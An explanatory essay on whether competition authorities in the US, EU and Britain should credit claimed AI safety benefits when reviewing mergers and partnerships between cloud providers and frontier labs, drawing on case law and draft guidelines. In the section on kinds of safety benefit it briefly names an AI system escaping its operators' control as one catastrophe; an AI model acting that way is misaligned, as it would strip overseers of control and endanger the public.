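# Should merger and partnership reviews credit claimed safety benefits of AI deals?

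## What merger and partnership reviews decide, and what a safety benefit would be

In a merger review, a competition authority examines whether an acquisition or similar deal would harm competition. The authority can clear the deal, oppose it, or clear it on conditions. Deals also bring benefits, such as lower costs, better products or more research. Most merger regimes let companies argue that these benefits offset the harm, according to *Efficiencies in Merger control* (García Pabón, 2025), a background paper for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Lawyers and economists call such benefits efficiencies and the argument the efficiency defence.

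Suppose a cloud provider, which rents out large-scale computing as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do, wants to buy a frontier lab, one of the few companies that develop the most capable general AI models. The provider already sells its own models, and the authority reviewing the deal concludes that it would weaken competition. The two companies reply that the deal would also make AI safer because the lab's safety researchers would get more computing power, its models would have better security, and it could stop rushing releases to keep up with a rival. Should the authority count these claimed benefits in the deal's favor?

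### What the authority asks, and who has to prove it

Merger reviews decide whether a deal would harm competition, which is a narrower question than whether it would be good for the world. The test in British law is whether a merger may be expected to cause a "substantial lessening of competition". American law uses nearly the same words, and the European Union's test is whether the deal would significantly impede effective competition. In its inquiries, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) follows its *Merger Assessment Guidelines* (2026), which treat competition as rivalry over time for customers' business. Rivalry pushes firms to cut prices, raise quality and bring out new products, because firms that do so take business from those that don't. The CMA sets no market-share threshold for a substantial loss of competition, and a loss in one small segment of a market can be enough.

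To decide on a merger, the authority compares the likely future with the deal to the likely future without it. It also needs a theory of harm, which is a hypothesis about how the deal would weaken rivalry. There are at least two for the cloud provider and the lab. The first is that customers would no longer be able to play the provider's models off against the lab's. The second is that the provider could withhold computing power from rival labs or keep the lab's models off rival clouds, which competition lawyers call foreclosure. *AI Dealmaking in an Era of Industrial Policy* (2026), an overview by the law firm Freshfields, includes foreclosure among the common concerns about AI deals.

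In the United States, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission enforce merger law and have to persuade a court. *Efficiencies in Merger Control* (2025), their note to the OECD, describes three steps. The agency must first make a prima facie case, meaning evidence that would condemn the deal if nobody answered it. The companies then try to rebut that case, and they can present efficiencies at this step. The stronger the agency's case, the more evidence the companies must bring. If they succeed, the agency has to produce further evidence, and it bears the burden of persuading the court throughout. The CMA, by contrast, decides for itself. It can open an in-depth inquiry if there is a "realistic prospect" of a substantial lessening of competition. The standard in that inquiry is the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not.

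Authorities generally expect the companies to prove the benefits. In *Out-of-Market Efficiencies in Competition Enforcement*, another OECD paper, Davies (2023) explained that efficiency claims mostly concern the companies' own businesses, which they know far better than any authority can. The claims usually have to meet three conditions.

An efficiency must be verifiable, meaning that the authority can test the evidence for it. A statement that the merged company will take safety seriously would fail this requirement. A board paper that predates the review and reserves a stated share of the provider's chips for the lab's safety team would be stronger evidence, because the CMA gives more weight to documents that companies wrote in the ordinary course of business (CMA, *Merger efficiencies*).

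The benefit must also be merger-specific, meaning that the companies could not realistically achieve it by means less harmful to competition. The alternatives the CMA considers include growing without a merger, investing in staff and research, and signing a licence. According to Davies, Brazil's authority does not treat a benefit as merger-specific if a plausible and less restrictive alternative would deliver it in under two years.

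The remaining condition is that the benefit must reach the customers whom the deal would otherwise harm, and be large enough to make up for that harm. This condition can determine whether a merger counts as beneficial. In a calculation published in 1968, as Davies recounts it, the economist Oliver Williamson showed that a merger that raised prices by 20% in a previously competitive market could still increase total welfare if it cut costs by as little as 4%. Total welfare adds the companies' profits to the customers' gains, so savings that the owners keep count in full. Most authorities instead apply some form of consumer welfare standard, under which those savings do not make up for the higher prices customers pay.

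The European Commission's draft merger guidelines kept all three conditions, according to *Efficiencies in the Draft EU Merger Guidelines*, a Wolters Kluwer legal commentary. The Commission adopted the final version on 7 December 2026, as EUbusiness reported in *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026).

Few efficiency claims succeed in merger review. García Pabón concluded that efficiencies are almost never the most important argument in a merger decision. One reason is that they tend not to materialise in highly concentrated markets, where companies most need them. According to the DOJ and FTC, no US court has ever found that efficiencies justified an otherwise anticompetitive merger. A safety claim would therefore start from a weak position even if safety were an ordinary benefit.

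### Which deals a merger authority can reach

All this presupposes that merger law applies, and for AI deals that is often in doubt.

An outright acquisition is the simple case. One company buys all or most of another, gains control of it, and has to notify the authorities if the deal passes certain thresholds, usually of turnover or value. The US agencies can also challenge acquisitions below the thresholds.

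In a minority investment, the technology company takes a stake in the lab but does not control it. Many merger regimes, including the EU's, require companies to notify a deal only if it gives one control over the other. Others can require notification of a large stake even without control, and Freshfields includes the United States, Germany, Japan and Australia among these. British law has an intermediate standard, "material influence" over the other company's policy, which a shareholder can have with a stake well short of a majority.

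An exclusive partnership is a contract, often paired with a minority stake, in which a lab agrees, for instance, to buy its computing from one provider or license its models to one seller. Merger law applies only if the combined rights amount to control or, in Britain, material influence. Otherwise, the general competition rules on restrictive agreements and abuse of a dominant position apply. Authorities usually apply these rules after the conduct has begun. Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, objected that by then the lab already depends on its provider.

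In a licence-and-hire deal, the buyer licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company. Hiring people is not normally a merger. But according to Freshfields, authorities in the US, the EU and China may treat the deal as a merger, whatever its label, if intellectual property, customer relationships or other assets move with the staff and together they make up a working business.

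If a partnership falls outside merger law, no merger authority weighs its harms against its benefits, and the companies never have to prove their safety claims. This happens often. Vaithyanathan surveyed eight deals between large technology companies and AI developers, and authorities had placed nearly all of them outside merger law. The rules on agreements have their own efficiency tests, but these apply only if an authority or a rival brings a case.

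### Three kinds of safety benefit

"Safer AI" can mean at least three things, and they fare very differently under the condition about harmed customers.

The most familiar safety benefit is a more reliable product for its buyers. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' records wants one that does not invent drug doses. It can test for this before it buys, it will pay more for a model that does well, and it can switch if a rival's model does better. Reliability is therefore a form of quality, which the CMA reads broadly enough to include the privacy of a digital service's users, the sustainability of a product and the reassurance of a well-known brand. An authority could consider it without any new doctrine. But treating reliability as quality also weakens the companies' case, because rivalry normally drives quality up. The authority will want to know why a lab with one fewer competitor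 would keep improving its product.

Protection against misuse is harder to classify. A model might refuse to help a fraudster write thousands of convincing emails, or to help a hacker break into a water company. The would-be victims gain most, and many of them have never bought anything from the lab. Some customers gain too. For example, a bank that builds a service on the model does not want that service used for fraud. Other customers lose, such as a security researcher whose legitimate questions the model now refuses to answer. An authority would have to examine who the customers harmed by the deal are to judge whether they gain overall.

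Of the claimed safety benefits, a lower risk of catastrophe is the least like ordinary product quality. Such catastrophes include an AI system escaping its operators' control or helping someone make a weapon capable of killing millions. Everyone benefits from the lower risk, whether or not they use AI, and no customer can buy the protection for themselves alone. Customers therefore have little reason to pay for it, and competition for their business will not reliably supply it. This gives the companies' argument its force. If companies claim that a merger will improve reliability, an authority can answer that competition would do the same without the merger, but that answer is much weaker for catastrophic risk.

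The difficulty is that most of the benefit goes to people outside the harmed market. Davies discusses a close parallel from environmental policy, in which competing firms agree to withdraw their cheapest, most carbon-intensive products. Buyers of those products lose, while people everywhere gain a little from lower emissions.

A hypothetical example shows how much the two ways of counting can differ. Suppose the purchase of the lab costs 10 million customers $50 each, or $500 million in total, and lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people by one in a million. The expected number of lives saved is 8,000, including 10 customers. If a life is worth $10 million, the world gains $80 billion, of which the customers gain $100 million. The deal passes under a rule that counts everyone's welfare, but it fails under a rule that the harmed customers must be no worse off,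 because they lose $500 million and gain only $100 million. US law does not count benefits outside the harmed market, while EU and British law each count some of them under their own conditions.

The favourable answer also depends heavily on the assumed reduction in risk. If that reduction is one in a billion, the gain to the whole world drops to $80 million and the deal fails on either count. It is hard to imagine evidence that would let an authority tell one in a million from one in a billion. Environmental claims are easier in this respect because, as Davies points out, other public bodies often already have values for pollutants that a competition authority can borrow. No comparable values are in common use for AI catastrophe. Davies also argues that if society wants a higher standard than the law now requires, the government could presumably set one, and it is unclear why a competition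 authority should accept a loss of competition to get it. The same objection applies to AI safety.

### How a deal might make AI safer

Companies could point to four routes from a deal to a safety benefit.

One possible safety benefit is more computing power for safety research. Researchers who test models for dangerous abilities, or study how a model arrives at its answers, need to run large models many times, and inside a lab they compete for chips with the teams that train and sell the next model. A cloud provider could supply more chips, but the safety team might not receive them, since the same chips could train a more capable model sooner. The CMA asks whether the merged company would have both the ability and the incentive to deliver each efficiency, and incentive looks harder to show here.

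If one company has better methods for testing models before release, or for detecting misuse afterwards, a merger could also spread them to the other. This benefit fits existing categories fairly well, since the CMA's examples of efficiencies include improved quality through "knowledge transfers between the merging firms", such as shared technologies or organisational techniques. But the more careful company could also adopt the habits of the less careful one.

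The companies might also promise better security for model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model and can remove its safeguards. A large cloud provider employs more security staff than a young lab can, and it controls the data centres where the weights are stored. The benefit would fall mainly under misuse and catastrophe, because most of a thief's victims would not be the lab's customers. To test merger-specificity, an authority would probably ask why the lab could not get the same protection as a paying customer of the provider.

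The last way a deal could improve safety is by reducing race pressure, the incentive to cut safety work in order to release a model before rivals do. Suppose two labs are about to release models. Each would like to test for three months, but a lab that waits loses customers to one that doesn't, so both test for one month. If one company owned both labs, neither would need to rush to beat the other. Labs outside the deal would still be racing, though, and a lab that gained a cloud provider's funding might race harder than before.

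Unlike extra chips or better security, reduced race pressure comes about because the deal reduces competition. The customers each lab feared losing have one fewer supplier to choose from after the merger. The DOJ and FTC reject efficiencies that "themselves reduce competition", even when they improve the merging companies' operations. The CMA lets an efficiency prevent a finding of harm only if it enhances rivalry, although British law has a separate category, relevant customer benefits, for gains that do not. Companies that defend a deal on the grounds that it reduces race pressure therefore need the authority to accept the same loss of rivalry as both a harm and a benefit.

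## What United States law allows authorities to credit

A company will find little support in American merger law for defending a deal on the grounds that it reduces race pressure. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits any acquisition whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition" in any line of commerce in any part of the country. The section has no exception for lower costs, public safety or any other benefit. The benefits companies can claim depend on how courts have interpreted it, mostly in cases about banks, health insurance, bleach and baby food.

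### Benefits outside the affected market

In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the US Supreme Court blocked a merger between the second and third largest of the 42 commercial banks in the Philadelphia area. The merged bank would have held at least 30% of the area's business, and the share of the two largest banks would have risen from about 44% to 59%. The Court presumed harm from those figures. Under its rule, a merger that gives one firm an undue share of a market and significantly raises concentration is unlawful unless the companies clearly show that it is unlikely to harm competition.

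One of the banks' three justifications was that they had to merge to follow their customers to the suburbs. The Court replied that they could open branches there, an early form of the requirement that a benefit be merger-specific. Another was that a larger bank could compete with New York's banks for very large loans. The Court refused to let a gain in competition in one market excuse a loss in another, because every firm in an industry could then keep merging until it matched the leader. In Philadelphia, even a merger of all the city's banks would have created a bank smaller than New York's largest.

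The banks also argued that the city needed a bigger bank to attract business and develop its economy. Of their three arguments, this is the closest to a claim about catastrophic risk, because the whole community would have benefited. The Supreme Court held that an anticompetitive merger is unlawful even if it seems beneficial "on some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits". It reasoned that judges are not ordinarily competent to make a value choice of that size, and that Congress had already made this one, knowing that preserving competition might mean giving up some benefits.

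The Court left open an exception for a bank that needed a merger to avoid insolvency. A frontier lab close to bankruptcy might try a similar argument, for instance that only a buyer could keep its model weights secure, but a healthy lab could not.

### Whether efficiencies are a defence at all

Procter & Gamble made detergents but no bleach when it bought Clorox in 1957. Clorox had 48.8% of national household liquid bleach sales. Procter spent more than $80 million a year on advertising and received large volume discounts, while Clorox spent less than $4 million. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Procter & Gamble Co* (1967), the US Supreme Court found the purchase unlawful. It reasoned that smaller bleach makers would compete more cautiously, new ones would hesitate to enter, and Procter would no longer be a potential entrant itself.

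The Court addressed the savings in two sentences. It wrote, "Possible economies cannot be used as a defense to illegality," and reasoned that Congress knew some anticompetitive mergers would also bring economies but chose to protect competition.

Justice Harlan agreed with the result but objected to this reasoning. He argued that Congress must have favoured competition partly because it makes companies operate more efficiently, so companies should be able to prove economies and have them weighed against the harm. Procter would still have lost, because Harlan wanted savings in real resources and Procter had shown only that it paid less for the same advertising. Under his test, an AI lab could show an efficiency if a deal let it run the same safety tests on fewer chips, but not if it only got a discount on its buyer's chips.

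Later courts softened the 1967 ruling by stressing the word "possible". They read the Supreme Court as rejecting speculative economies but leaving open whether to credit proven ones.

### How much proof courts demand

The leading case on proof is the D.C. Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. H.J. Heinz Co. and Milnot Holding Corporation* (2001). Gerber had 65% of the American market for jarred baby food, Heinz had 17.4%, and Beech-Nut, which Milnot owned, had 15.4%. Heinz agreed to buy Beech-Nut for $185 million and argued that the combined company would compete better against Gerber.

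Courts and agencies measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. The baby food market scored 4,775, and the proposed merger would have added 510 points. The agencies' guidelines at the time presumed a merger was harmful if it raised the index by more than 100 points, to a level above 1,800. AI deals could easily exceed both thresholds. If five labs each had 20% of a market, the index would be 2,000, and a merger between any two would raise it by 800.

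With concentration this high, the D.C. Circuit required "extraordinary efficiencies", and more than speculation and promises about how the company would behave after the merger. It then went through the claims:

- Heinz planned to move Beech-Nut's production from a plant built in 1907 to its own modern one, which ran at 40% of capacity. It claimed a saving of 43%. But that was 43% of processing costs only. Measured against all of Beech-Nut's variable manufacturing costs, the saving was 22.3%, and Heinz's lawyer could not tell the judges how to work out the figure for the combined company, which was the one they needed.
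- Heinz would also acquire Beech-Nut's better recipes. The court wanted to know whether Heinz could have developed equally good ones for less than the price of the merger. The trial judge had never looked into it, and Heinz's lawyer conceded that money could improve the taste of its food.
- The companies said that neither could afford to launch new products without a presence in at least 70% of supermarkets. Their expert relied on a chart of 27 grocery launches from a single year, which showed revenue but not profit. The court called this kind of innovation defence often speculative.

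The recipes are a useful comparison for claims about safety methods. If a cloud provider says it needs to buy a lab to get the lab's techniques for testing models, a court would ask how much it would cost the provider to develop similar techniques itself. Claims about safety research would face a further obstacle because, according to the guidelines the court quoted, research efficiencies are potentially substantial but harder to verify than savings from moving production, and may result from anticompetitive cuts in output.

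The court ruled only on a preliminary injunction, so it did not finally decide whether the efficiencies were real. This made no practical difference because Heinz abandoned the deal within hours of the ruling, as the trial judge, Robertson, later recorded.

### The dispute in Anthem

Sixteen years later the same court had to decide whether savings of $2.4 billion a year could justify a merger between two of the four national health insurers, Anthem and Cigna. Anthem had negotiated lower prices with doctors and hospitals than Cigna, which had better programmes for keeping employees healthy. Anthem said the merger would give customers Cigna's product at Anthem's prices.

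In *United States of America, et al. v. Anthem, Inc* (2017), the D.C. Circuit majority doubted that the law recognises an efficiency defence. It considered the 1967 ruling still binding, and it read the court's own precedent in the baby food case as allowing efficiencies only as evidence against the government's initial showing of harm. Because Anthem would lose on the facts anyway, the majority assumed that a defence existed without deciding the question.

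A company that uses efficiencies as rebuttal argues that the deal will not harm competition, for example because two weak firms will together challenge a strong one. A company that uses them as a defence admits the harm to competition and asks the court to accept it in exchange for another benefit. A more reliable model can serve as rebuttal because it could help a merged lab win customers from a bigger rival. A lower chance of catastrophe would need the full defence, which may not exist in US law, because it would not restore the competition that customers lose.

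Anthem's evidence failed in ways that evidence for a safety claim might also fail. Its executives testified that they had tried for "probably a decade" to match Cigna's health programmes, but they could not say how much money or time they had spent. The court was unwilling to let customers lose Cigna just because Anthem had neglected its own product. Anthem's expert assumed that customers would receive 98% of the savings, but company documents included discussions of how to keep them. Even Cigna's executives disputed the projections. Doctors who were paid less might also provide less care, so lower prices could come with lower quality.

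In the D.C. Circuit, the majority and Judge Millett, in a concurring opinion, agreed that antitrust law protects quality, variety and innovation as well as low prices. This helps a lab that can prove it will make better products, but it also means that the loss of an innovative rival is a harm in itself.

Judge Kavanaugh argued in dissent that Supreme Court decisions of the 1970s, above all *General Dynamics* (1974), had turned merger law towards effects on consumers, and that courts now had to take efficiencies into account. By his reading of the evidence, employers would save $1.7 billion to $3.3 billion a year and pay at most $930 million more in fees. But he would not have cleared the merger outright. He wanted the trial court to determine whether the lower prices came from ordinary bargaining or from monopsony, a buyer's power to force prices below the competitive level, which he thought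 might make the merger unlawful. So even the judge most favourable to efficiencies in this case would not have credited a gain that came from unlawful market power, and reduced race pressure between AI developers looks like a gain of that kind.

Anthem (2017) asked the Supreme Court to settle the disagreement, listing the Third and Ninth Circuits as agreeing with the majority and the Eighth and Eleventh as agreeing with the dissent. The merger collapsed that month, before the Court could take up the question. Kavanaugh joined the Supreme Court the following year.

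### Whether efficiencies alone have ever saved a merger

Millett surveyed the appeals courts in 2017 and wrote that none had held that cost savings alone could justify an anticompetitive merger. Her finding agrees with what the DOJ and FTC later told the OECD about US courts in general.

In the baby food case, Judge Robertson refused to stop the merger because he thought it would probably increase competition. WilmerHale's *Heinz/Beech-Nut* (2000), a law firm's note from that week, described efficiencies as central to his analysis. The appeals court reversed his decision. In 2020 a federal judge in New York allowed the mobile operators T-Mobile and Sprint to merge and gave some credit to their promised network improvements. But he also relied on Sprint's weakness as a competitor and on remedies that federal regulators had negotiated. Efficiencies have therefore helped companies win, but alongside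 other evidence that competition would survive.

### What the agencies' guidelines require

The DOJ and FTC describe how they assess mergers in their joint *Merger Guidelines*, which they last rewrote in 2023. The section on efficiencies starts with the 1967 ruling. It allows companies to raise efficiencies only as rebuttal, and they have to meet four conditions.

The benefit must be merger-specific. The agencies consider whether the companies could achieve it through internal growth, contracts, a merger with another company, or a partial merger limited to the assets that produce the benefit. For a lab, a partial merger might mean selling only a security tool or a testing unit.

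A claimed safety benefit must be verifiable by a reliable method that doesn't depend on the companies' subjective predictions. If no such method exists, the agencies don't credit the benefit. This rule is severe for catastrophic risk, where the central problem is that there is no accepted method.

The benefit must also prevent a reduction in competition, and do so within a short time. Benefits that help only the merging firms do not qualify.

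Finally, the benefit must not come from an anticompetitive worsening of terms for the companies' trading partners. The 2010 guidelines, which the judges in the insurance case used, similarly excluded efficiencies that arise from anticompetitive reductions in output or service. If two labs merge and then release models less often because they no longer compete with each other, customers wait longer for new products. An agency could treat that delay as a reduction in output, even though the companies would call it caution.

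The guidelines also exclude benefits outside the affected market unless they prevent the loss of competition inside it. The 2010 version let the agencies consider a benefit in another market if no remedy could remove the harm without sacrificing that benefit. The 2023 version dropped this narrow exception.

After the change of administration, the FTC's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told staff in February 2025 that the guidelines remained in effect, and the DOJ took the same position. The agencies can replace the guidelines, which do not bind courts. A more generous version could change which deals the agencies challenge, but it could not overrule the Supreme Court on out-of-market benefits. Even under the current guidelines, officials who find a safety claim persuasive can decline to sue without a judge examining the claim.

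### The claim that competition itself is dangerous

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the US Supreme Court considered an argument closely related to the race-pressure argument. The society's code of ethics barred competitive bidding. Members could not quote a price until the client had provisionally chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The government sued under the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

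The Society defended the ban on safety grounds, arguing that price competition would push engineers to offer the lowest possible price, spend too little time on their designs and produce dangerous structures. The argument that a merger would protect the public by ending a race between two AI labs has the same form, except that the labs compete on release dates instead of price.

The Court refused to examine whether the engineers were right. Under the rule of reason, the test for most business agreements, judges decide whether a restraint promotes or suppresses competition, so a defence that competition itself is harmful does not fit the test. In the Court's view, Congress had judged that competition improves goods and services as well as lowering prices, and buyers who can choose among offers can choose on safety too. The Court accepted that there might be exceptions, but held that the statute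 did not let judges look for them. An exemption for every potentially dangerous product or service would have come close to repealing the act.

The ruling still left professions some freedom to set standards. Ethical rules can be lawful if they regulate and promote competition, and the Court said that the Society could seek approval for a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. The ruling also did not require competitive bidding. Quinn (1980) explained to fellow engineers in *The United States Supreme Court Decision* that the Society just could not stop members from bidding if they wanted to. A common format for reporting how often AI models make errors would probably be permitted, since it would help customers compare models.

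The engineers' case applies to some claimed benefits of mergers but not others. The engineers remained separate rivals and agreed not to compete in one respect, whereas a merger can combine staff, equipment and research, and some of its benefits don't depend on weaker rivalry. A company that promises more chips for safety research, or better protection for model weights, is not arguing that competition is bad, so the case is no obstacle to it. The analogy is strong for reduced race pressure, which depends on the loss of rivalry. The Philadelphia judgment had already rejected the idea that judges may override Congress's choice of competition when reviewing mergers. No analogy is needed for an exclusive partnership that falls outside merger law, because the Sherman Act covers such contracts directly.

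Companies could object that AI is a better candidate for an exception than engineering, because someone who commissions a bridge has good reason to care whether it stands, while the buyer of an AI model would bear almost none of the harm from a global catastrophe. This is a serious economic argument, but the 1978 ruling leaves such arguments to Congress.

### How the three safety benefits would fare

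A claim of greater reliability has the best chance of being credited. Suppose the lab has a method that halves the rate at which the provider's model invents drug doses. Hospitals that buy the model would get a better product in the same market where they lose a supplier. The companies would need test results that outsiders could reproduce, a timetable, and an explanation of why the provider could not license the method or develop one of its own. The improvement would also have to be large enough to keep the deal from harming competition, and in a market with only a handful of frontier labs, it would probably have to be extraordinary.

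Authorities could credit part of a claim that a deal improves protection against misuse. Gains to business customers such as the bank would count as product quality, and the companies could support the claim with evidence that they lost contracts over weak safeguards or that these customers pay more for stronger ones. Authorities would not credit benefits to potential victims outside the market, and they would weigh refusals of legitimate requests against the deal.

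A claim that a deal lowers the risk of catastrophe would probably fail. Nearly all of the benefit falls outside the market, no accepted method can verify it, and it does not make up for the lost competition. The companies might reply that the lower risk also protects their customers, who are members of the public. Even if a court accepted this, it would not help the companies much. In the earlier example, the customers' share of the gain was only a fifth of what they lost.

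### Whether courts should weigh everything

The American rule is also troubling in that example because it would block a deal expected to save thousands of lives in order to spare each customer a $50 loss. If the law is meant to make people better off, it seems arbitrary to leave out most of the people affected.

The burden of proof adds to the problem. Economists and business professors who supported Anthem complained that it is lopsided because claimed benefits must meet strict conditions, which could block good mergers. The D.C. Circuit answered that losing a competitor puts upward pressure on prices immediately, while Anthem's savings depended on further steps the company might not take. This reasoning fits safety claims well, because two labs stop being rivals on the day the deal closes, but the safety team gets its extra chips only if managers keep choosing to provide them.

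To weigh all of a merger's effects, judges would have to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, decide how much the merger changed it, and weigh that change against the prices customers pay for software. Competition lawyers and economists have no special knowledge of the first two questions and no obvious authority to decide the third. If courts accepted estimates of lives saved, companies would have a strong incentive to produce enormous ones, and most large AI deals would probably come with one.

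These objections apply more to courts and competition agencies than to the rest of government. Three years after the Philadelphia judgment, Congress passed the Bank Merger Act of 1966, which allows an anticompetitive bank merger if the benefits to "the convenience and needs of the community" clearly outweigh the harm. Banking regulators make the initial decision. Congress could write a similar clause for AI safety and give the technical judgement to a body whose staff can test models.

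## What European Union and British rules allow authorities to credit

American judges leave it to Congress to decide whether a benefit to society can excuse a loss of competition. The European Commission and the CMA have more discretion because their laws let them count some benefits outside the affected market. Both revised their approach to efficiencies in 2026.

The Commission reviews the largest mergers affecting the EU and, unlike the American agencies, can block a merger without going to court first. Its new merger guidelines replace versions from 2004 and 2008 and apply to mergers notified from 1 January 2027. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, presented them as a way for European companies to become "global champions", according to EUbusiness. Teresa Ribera, who heads competition policy, warned that they were not a blank cheque for oligopolies or monopolies, as El Español's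 *Bruselas relaja el control de fusiones para crear 'campeones europeos'* (2026) reported.

The details below come from the 30 April 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2026), and the adopted text may differ. In September, the EU's top competition official promised more clarity, including on how environmental resilience could help a deal, according to Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*.

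The draft's non-exhaustive list of things on which companies compete besides price includes quality, innovation, privacy, sustainability and resilience (the ability to withstand shocks), but not safety. Its examples of mergers that may help Europe include those that make companies more able and willing to invest in the security of critical infrastructure. A claim about protecting model weights might fit this example if the data centres that hold them count as critical infrastructure.

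### How companies prove a theory of benefit

The Commission has to substantiate a theory of harm. The companies answer with a theory of benefit, the EU's term for their account of how a deal helps competition and consumers. The cloud provider and the lab might argue that the provider will give the lab's safety team more chips, the team will find a way to stop the model from making up drug doses, hospitals will get a better product, and rivals will have to improve theirs.

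Both theories must be supported by a "sufficiently cogent and consistent body of evidence". The Commission then decides whether the merger as a whole is more likely than not to impede competition significantly. The "more likely than not" standard applies to that overall conclusion, not to each fact behind it. EU law does not presume that a merger is harmful or harmless, whereas American courts presume harm from high concentration.

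The requirements are still somewhat stricter for the companies than for the Commission. The companies have to quantify their benefits wherever that is reasonably possible, while the Commission does not have to quantify the harm to consumers in every case. The companies also need more and better evidence as the harm grows, and the Commission considers it highly unlikely that any efficiency could justify something close to a monopoly. According to the commentary on efficiencies published by Wolters Kluwer, the draft is stricter than the old guidelines in some respects, despite the promise of equal treatment.

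### Direct and dynamic benefits

A direct efficiency comes from combining the companies' assets, and customers should normally see it without delay. Using the lab's testing methods on the provider's own models would be one example, provided that the provider could not license them effectively.

A dynamic efficiency is a greater ability or incentive to invest or innovate, so extra chips for safety research would count. The companies would have to describe the research concretely and show that the merged company could do it and would profit from it. The research would have to begin soon after the deal closed, though the resulting product could arrive later. A lab that can already raise capital gets no credit merely for gaining a richer owner.

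Uncertain research counts at its expected value. If a project has a 20% chance of producing a safeguard worth $100 to each customer, the expected benefit is $20, which would not offset a $50 loss. Under the draft, innovation must also be "an important parameter of competition to which consumer demand is responsive" to receive credit. Hospitals respond when an AI system invents fewer drug doses, but few customers would change supplier because one lab did better research on keeping future systems under human control, so the Commission might give that research no credit however good it was.

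The usual measure of an improvement in quality is how much more customers would pay for it. Companies can estimate this from sales of similar products or from conjoint studies, which are surveys in which people choose between products with different features and prices. The Commission then deducts any increase in the merged company's price. If a hospital would pay $30,000 a year more for a safer model and the price goes up by $20,000, the hospital gains $10,000.

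Where exact figures are impossible, the companies have to show the benefit's rough size. A benefit of a higher order of magnitude than the harm may be enough, but one of similar size is not. This flexibility does little to help claims about catastrophe, because even the rough size of the benefit can be unclear. In the earlier example, the gain to the whole world could be far larger or far smaller than the customers' loss, depending on how much the deal cut the risk.

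### What the deal adds

To show that a benefit is merger-specific, the companies have to address every reasonably practical alternative, including established practice in their industry. They can argue that cooperation agreements are rare in their market, but AI companies could hardly do so, because partnerships and licences between technology companies and labs are common. Showing that a merger would be more profitable than a contract does not help either. A better argument is that some projects require competitors to share confidential know-how, which the Commission accepts can make a contract unrealistic. For example, a lab may well refuse to show a rival exactly how its safeguards fail.

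The Commission credits only benefits beyond what the companies would do anyway or must do by law. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks and protect them against cyberattacks. The Commission would therefore not credit a merged lab's promise to do only what the Act requires.

An existing partnership makes the added benefit of a merger even smaller. The Commission normally compares the merger with the partnership as it stands, unless the companies signed the partnership with the merger in view or did not intend it to last. If the lab already keeps its weights in the provider's secure data centres, it cannot claim that security as a benefit of the takeover. The comparison can also make the harm look smaller, because the partnership may already have weakened competition between the two companies.

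Reducing the pressure on labs to race fits poorly with any theory of benefit, because an efficiency has to preserve or enhance competition. The Commission would probably see slower releases as a loss of innovation. The companies could reply that longer testing gives customers a better product, but they would then need to explain why customers who wanted better-tested models had not rewarded a lab for offering them.

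### Weighing unlike harms and benefits

If a merger pushes prices up by $5 and lower costs push them down by $6 over the same period, the Commission can compare the two directly. With a safety claim, it would usually be weighing higher prices now against fewer accidents later. It can convert both into money using willingness to pay, and discount future effects to their present value. It may also give effects less weight the later they are expected. Later benefits must be larger and more likely when the harm is more certain and immediate.

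The Commission claims a margin of discretion over effects that cannot be converted into a common measure, and several groups objected. ICLE, an American law-and-economics research centre, argued that case-by-case discretion makes the guidelines less predictable and so less binding in practice. The European industry group ERT (2026) wanted the discretion limited and the same principles applied to harms and benefits. Their complaint is fair, but it is hard to see what formula the Commission could write for weighing the price of software against the risk of accidents.

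The Commission has never officially approved a merger because efficiencies outweighed a harm it had identified, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Merging for Competitiveness*. Analysis Group (2026), an economic consultancy, attributed this partly to companies' lack of rigorous analysis, which led the Commission to find most of their claims unsubstantiated. Efficiencies have played a supporting part in a few cases, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Draft EU Merger Guidelines* (2026). Most deals never reach the stage where efficiencies are weighed against harm. The Commission has approved more than 99% of past mergers, most of which raised no serious concern, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026).

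The new guidelines may change this record. A note by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* (2026), listed greater openness to efficiencies among the draft's aims. *Somewhere Over the Rainbow*, an academic critique, called the draft a "welcome but incomplete correction". By contrast, Barbini and Renié (2026) argued in *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation*, written for the European consumer organisation BEUC, that mergers had on average reduced innovation and raised markups. If they are right, the Commission has not been sceptical enough.

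### Collective benefits and the risk of catastrophe

Customers can benefit from quality in three ways under the draft, and AI safety could involve all of them. A hospital gets use value from a model that makes up fewer drug doses. A customer gets non-use value from a model that will not help fraudsters if concern for the victims leads them to pay more for it. A lower risk of catastrophe would be a collective benefit because it would reach society at large, not only the product's buyers.

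The Commission says collective benefits come from correcting consumption externalities, which are effects on other people that buyers ignore. For example, customers may value a more resilient market even if each thinks their own purchase is too small to affect the security of supply. AI could work similarly, since each subscription helps pay for a more capable and perhaps more dangerous model. Subscriptions are less closely linked to the danger if it comes from models that a lab uses only internally.

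The Commission counts a collective benefit only if the harmed customers largely overlap with the people who benefit, or are part of that group. The harmed customers' share of the collective benefit, together with any benefits they get inside the market, must fully compensate substantially all of them. These customers must also value the benefit, and the companies must show that it is verifiable and merger-specific.

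Overlap is the easy condition for catastrophic risk, because everyone gains from a lower risk, including every customer. Full compensation is much harder. Suppose a deal costs each customer an amount *h*, a life is worth *v*, and the deal lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone by *r*. Each customer's own expected gain is *r* × *v*, so full compensation requires:

*r* ≥ *h* / *v*

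With the earlier figures of $50 and $10 million, the deal would have to cut the risk by five in a million, or one in 200,000. If the authority could count everyone's gain, the requirement would fall in proportion to the customers' share of the population. With *N* customers in a population of *P*, it would be:

*r* ≥ (*N* / *P*) × (*h* / *v*)

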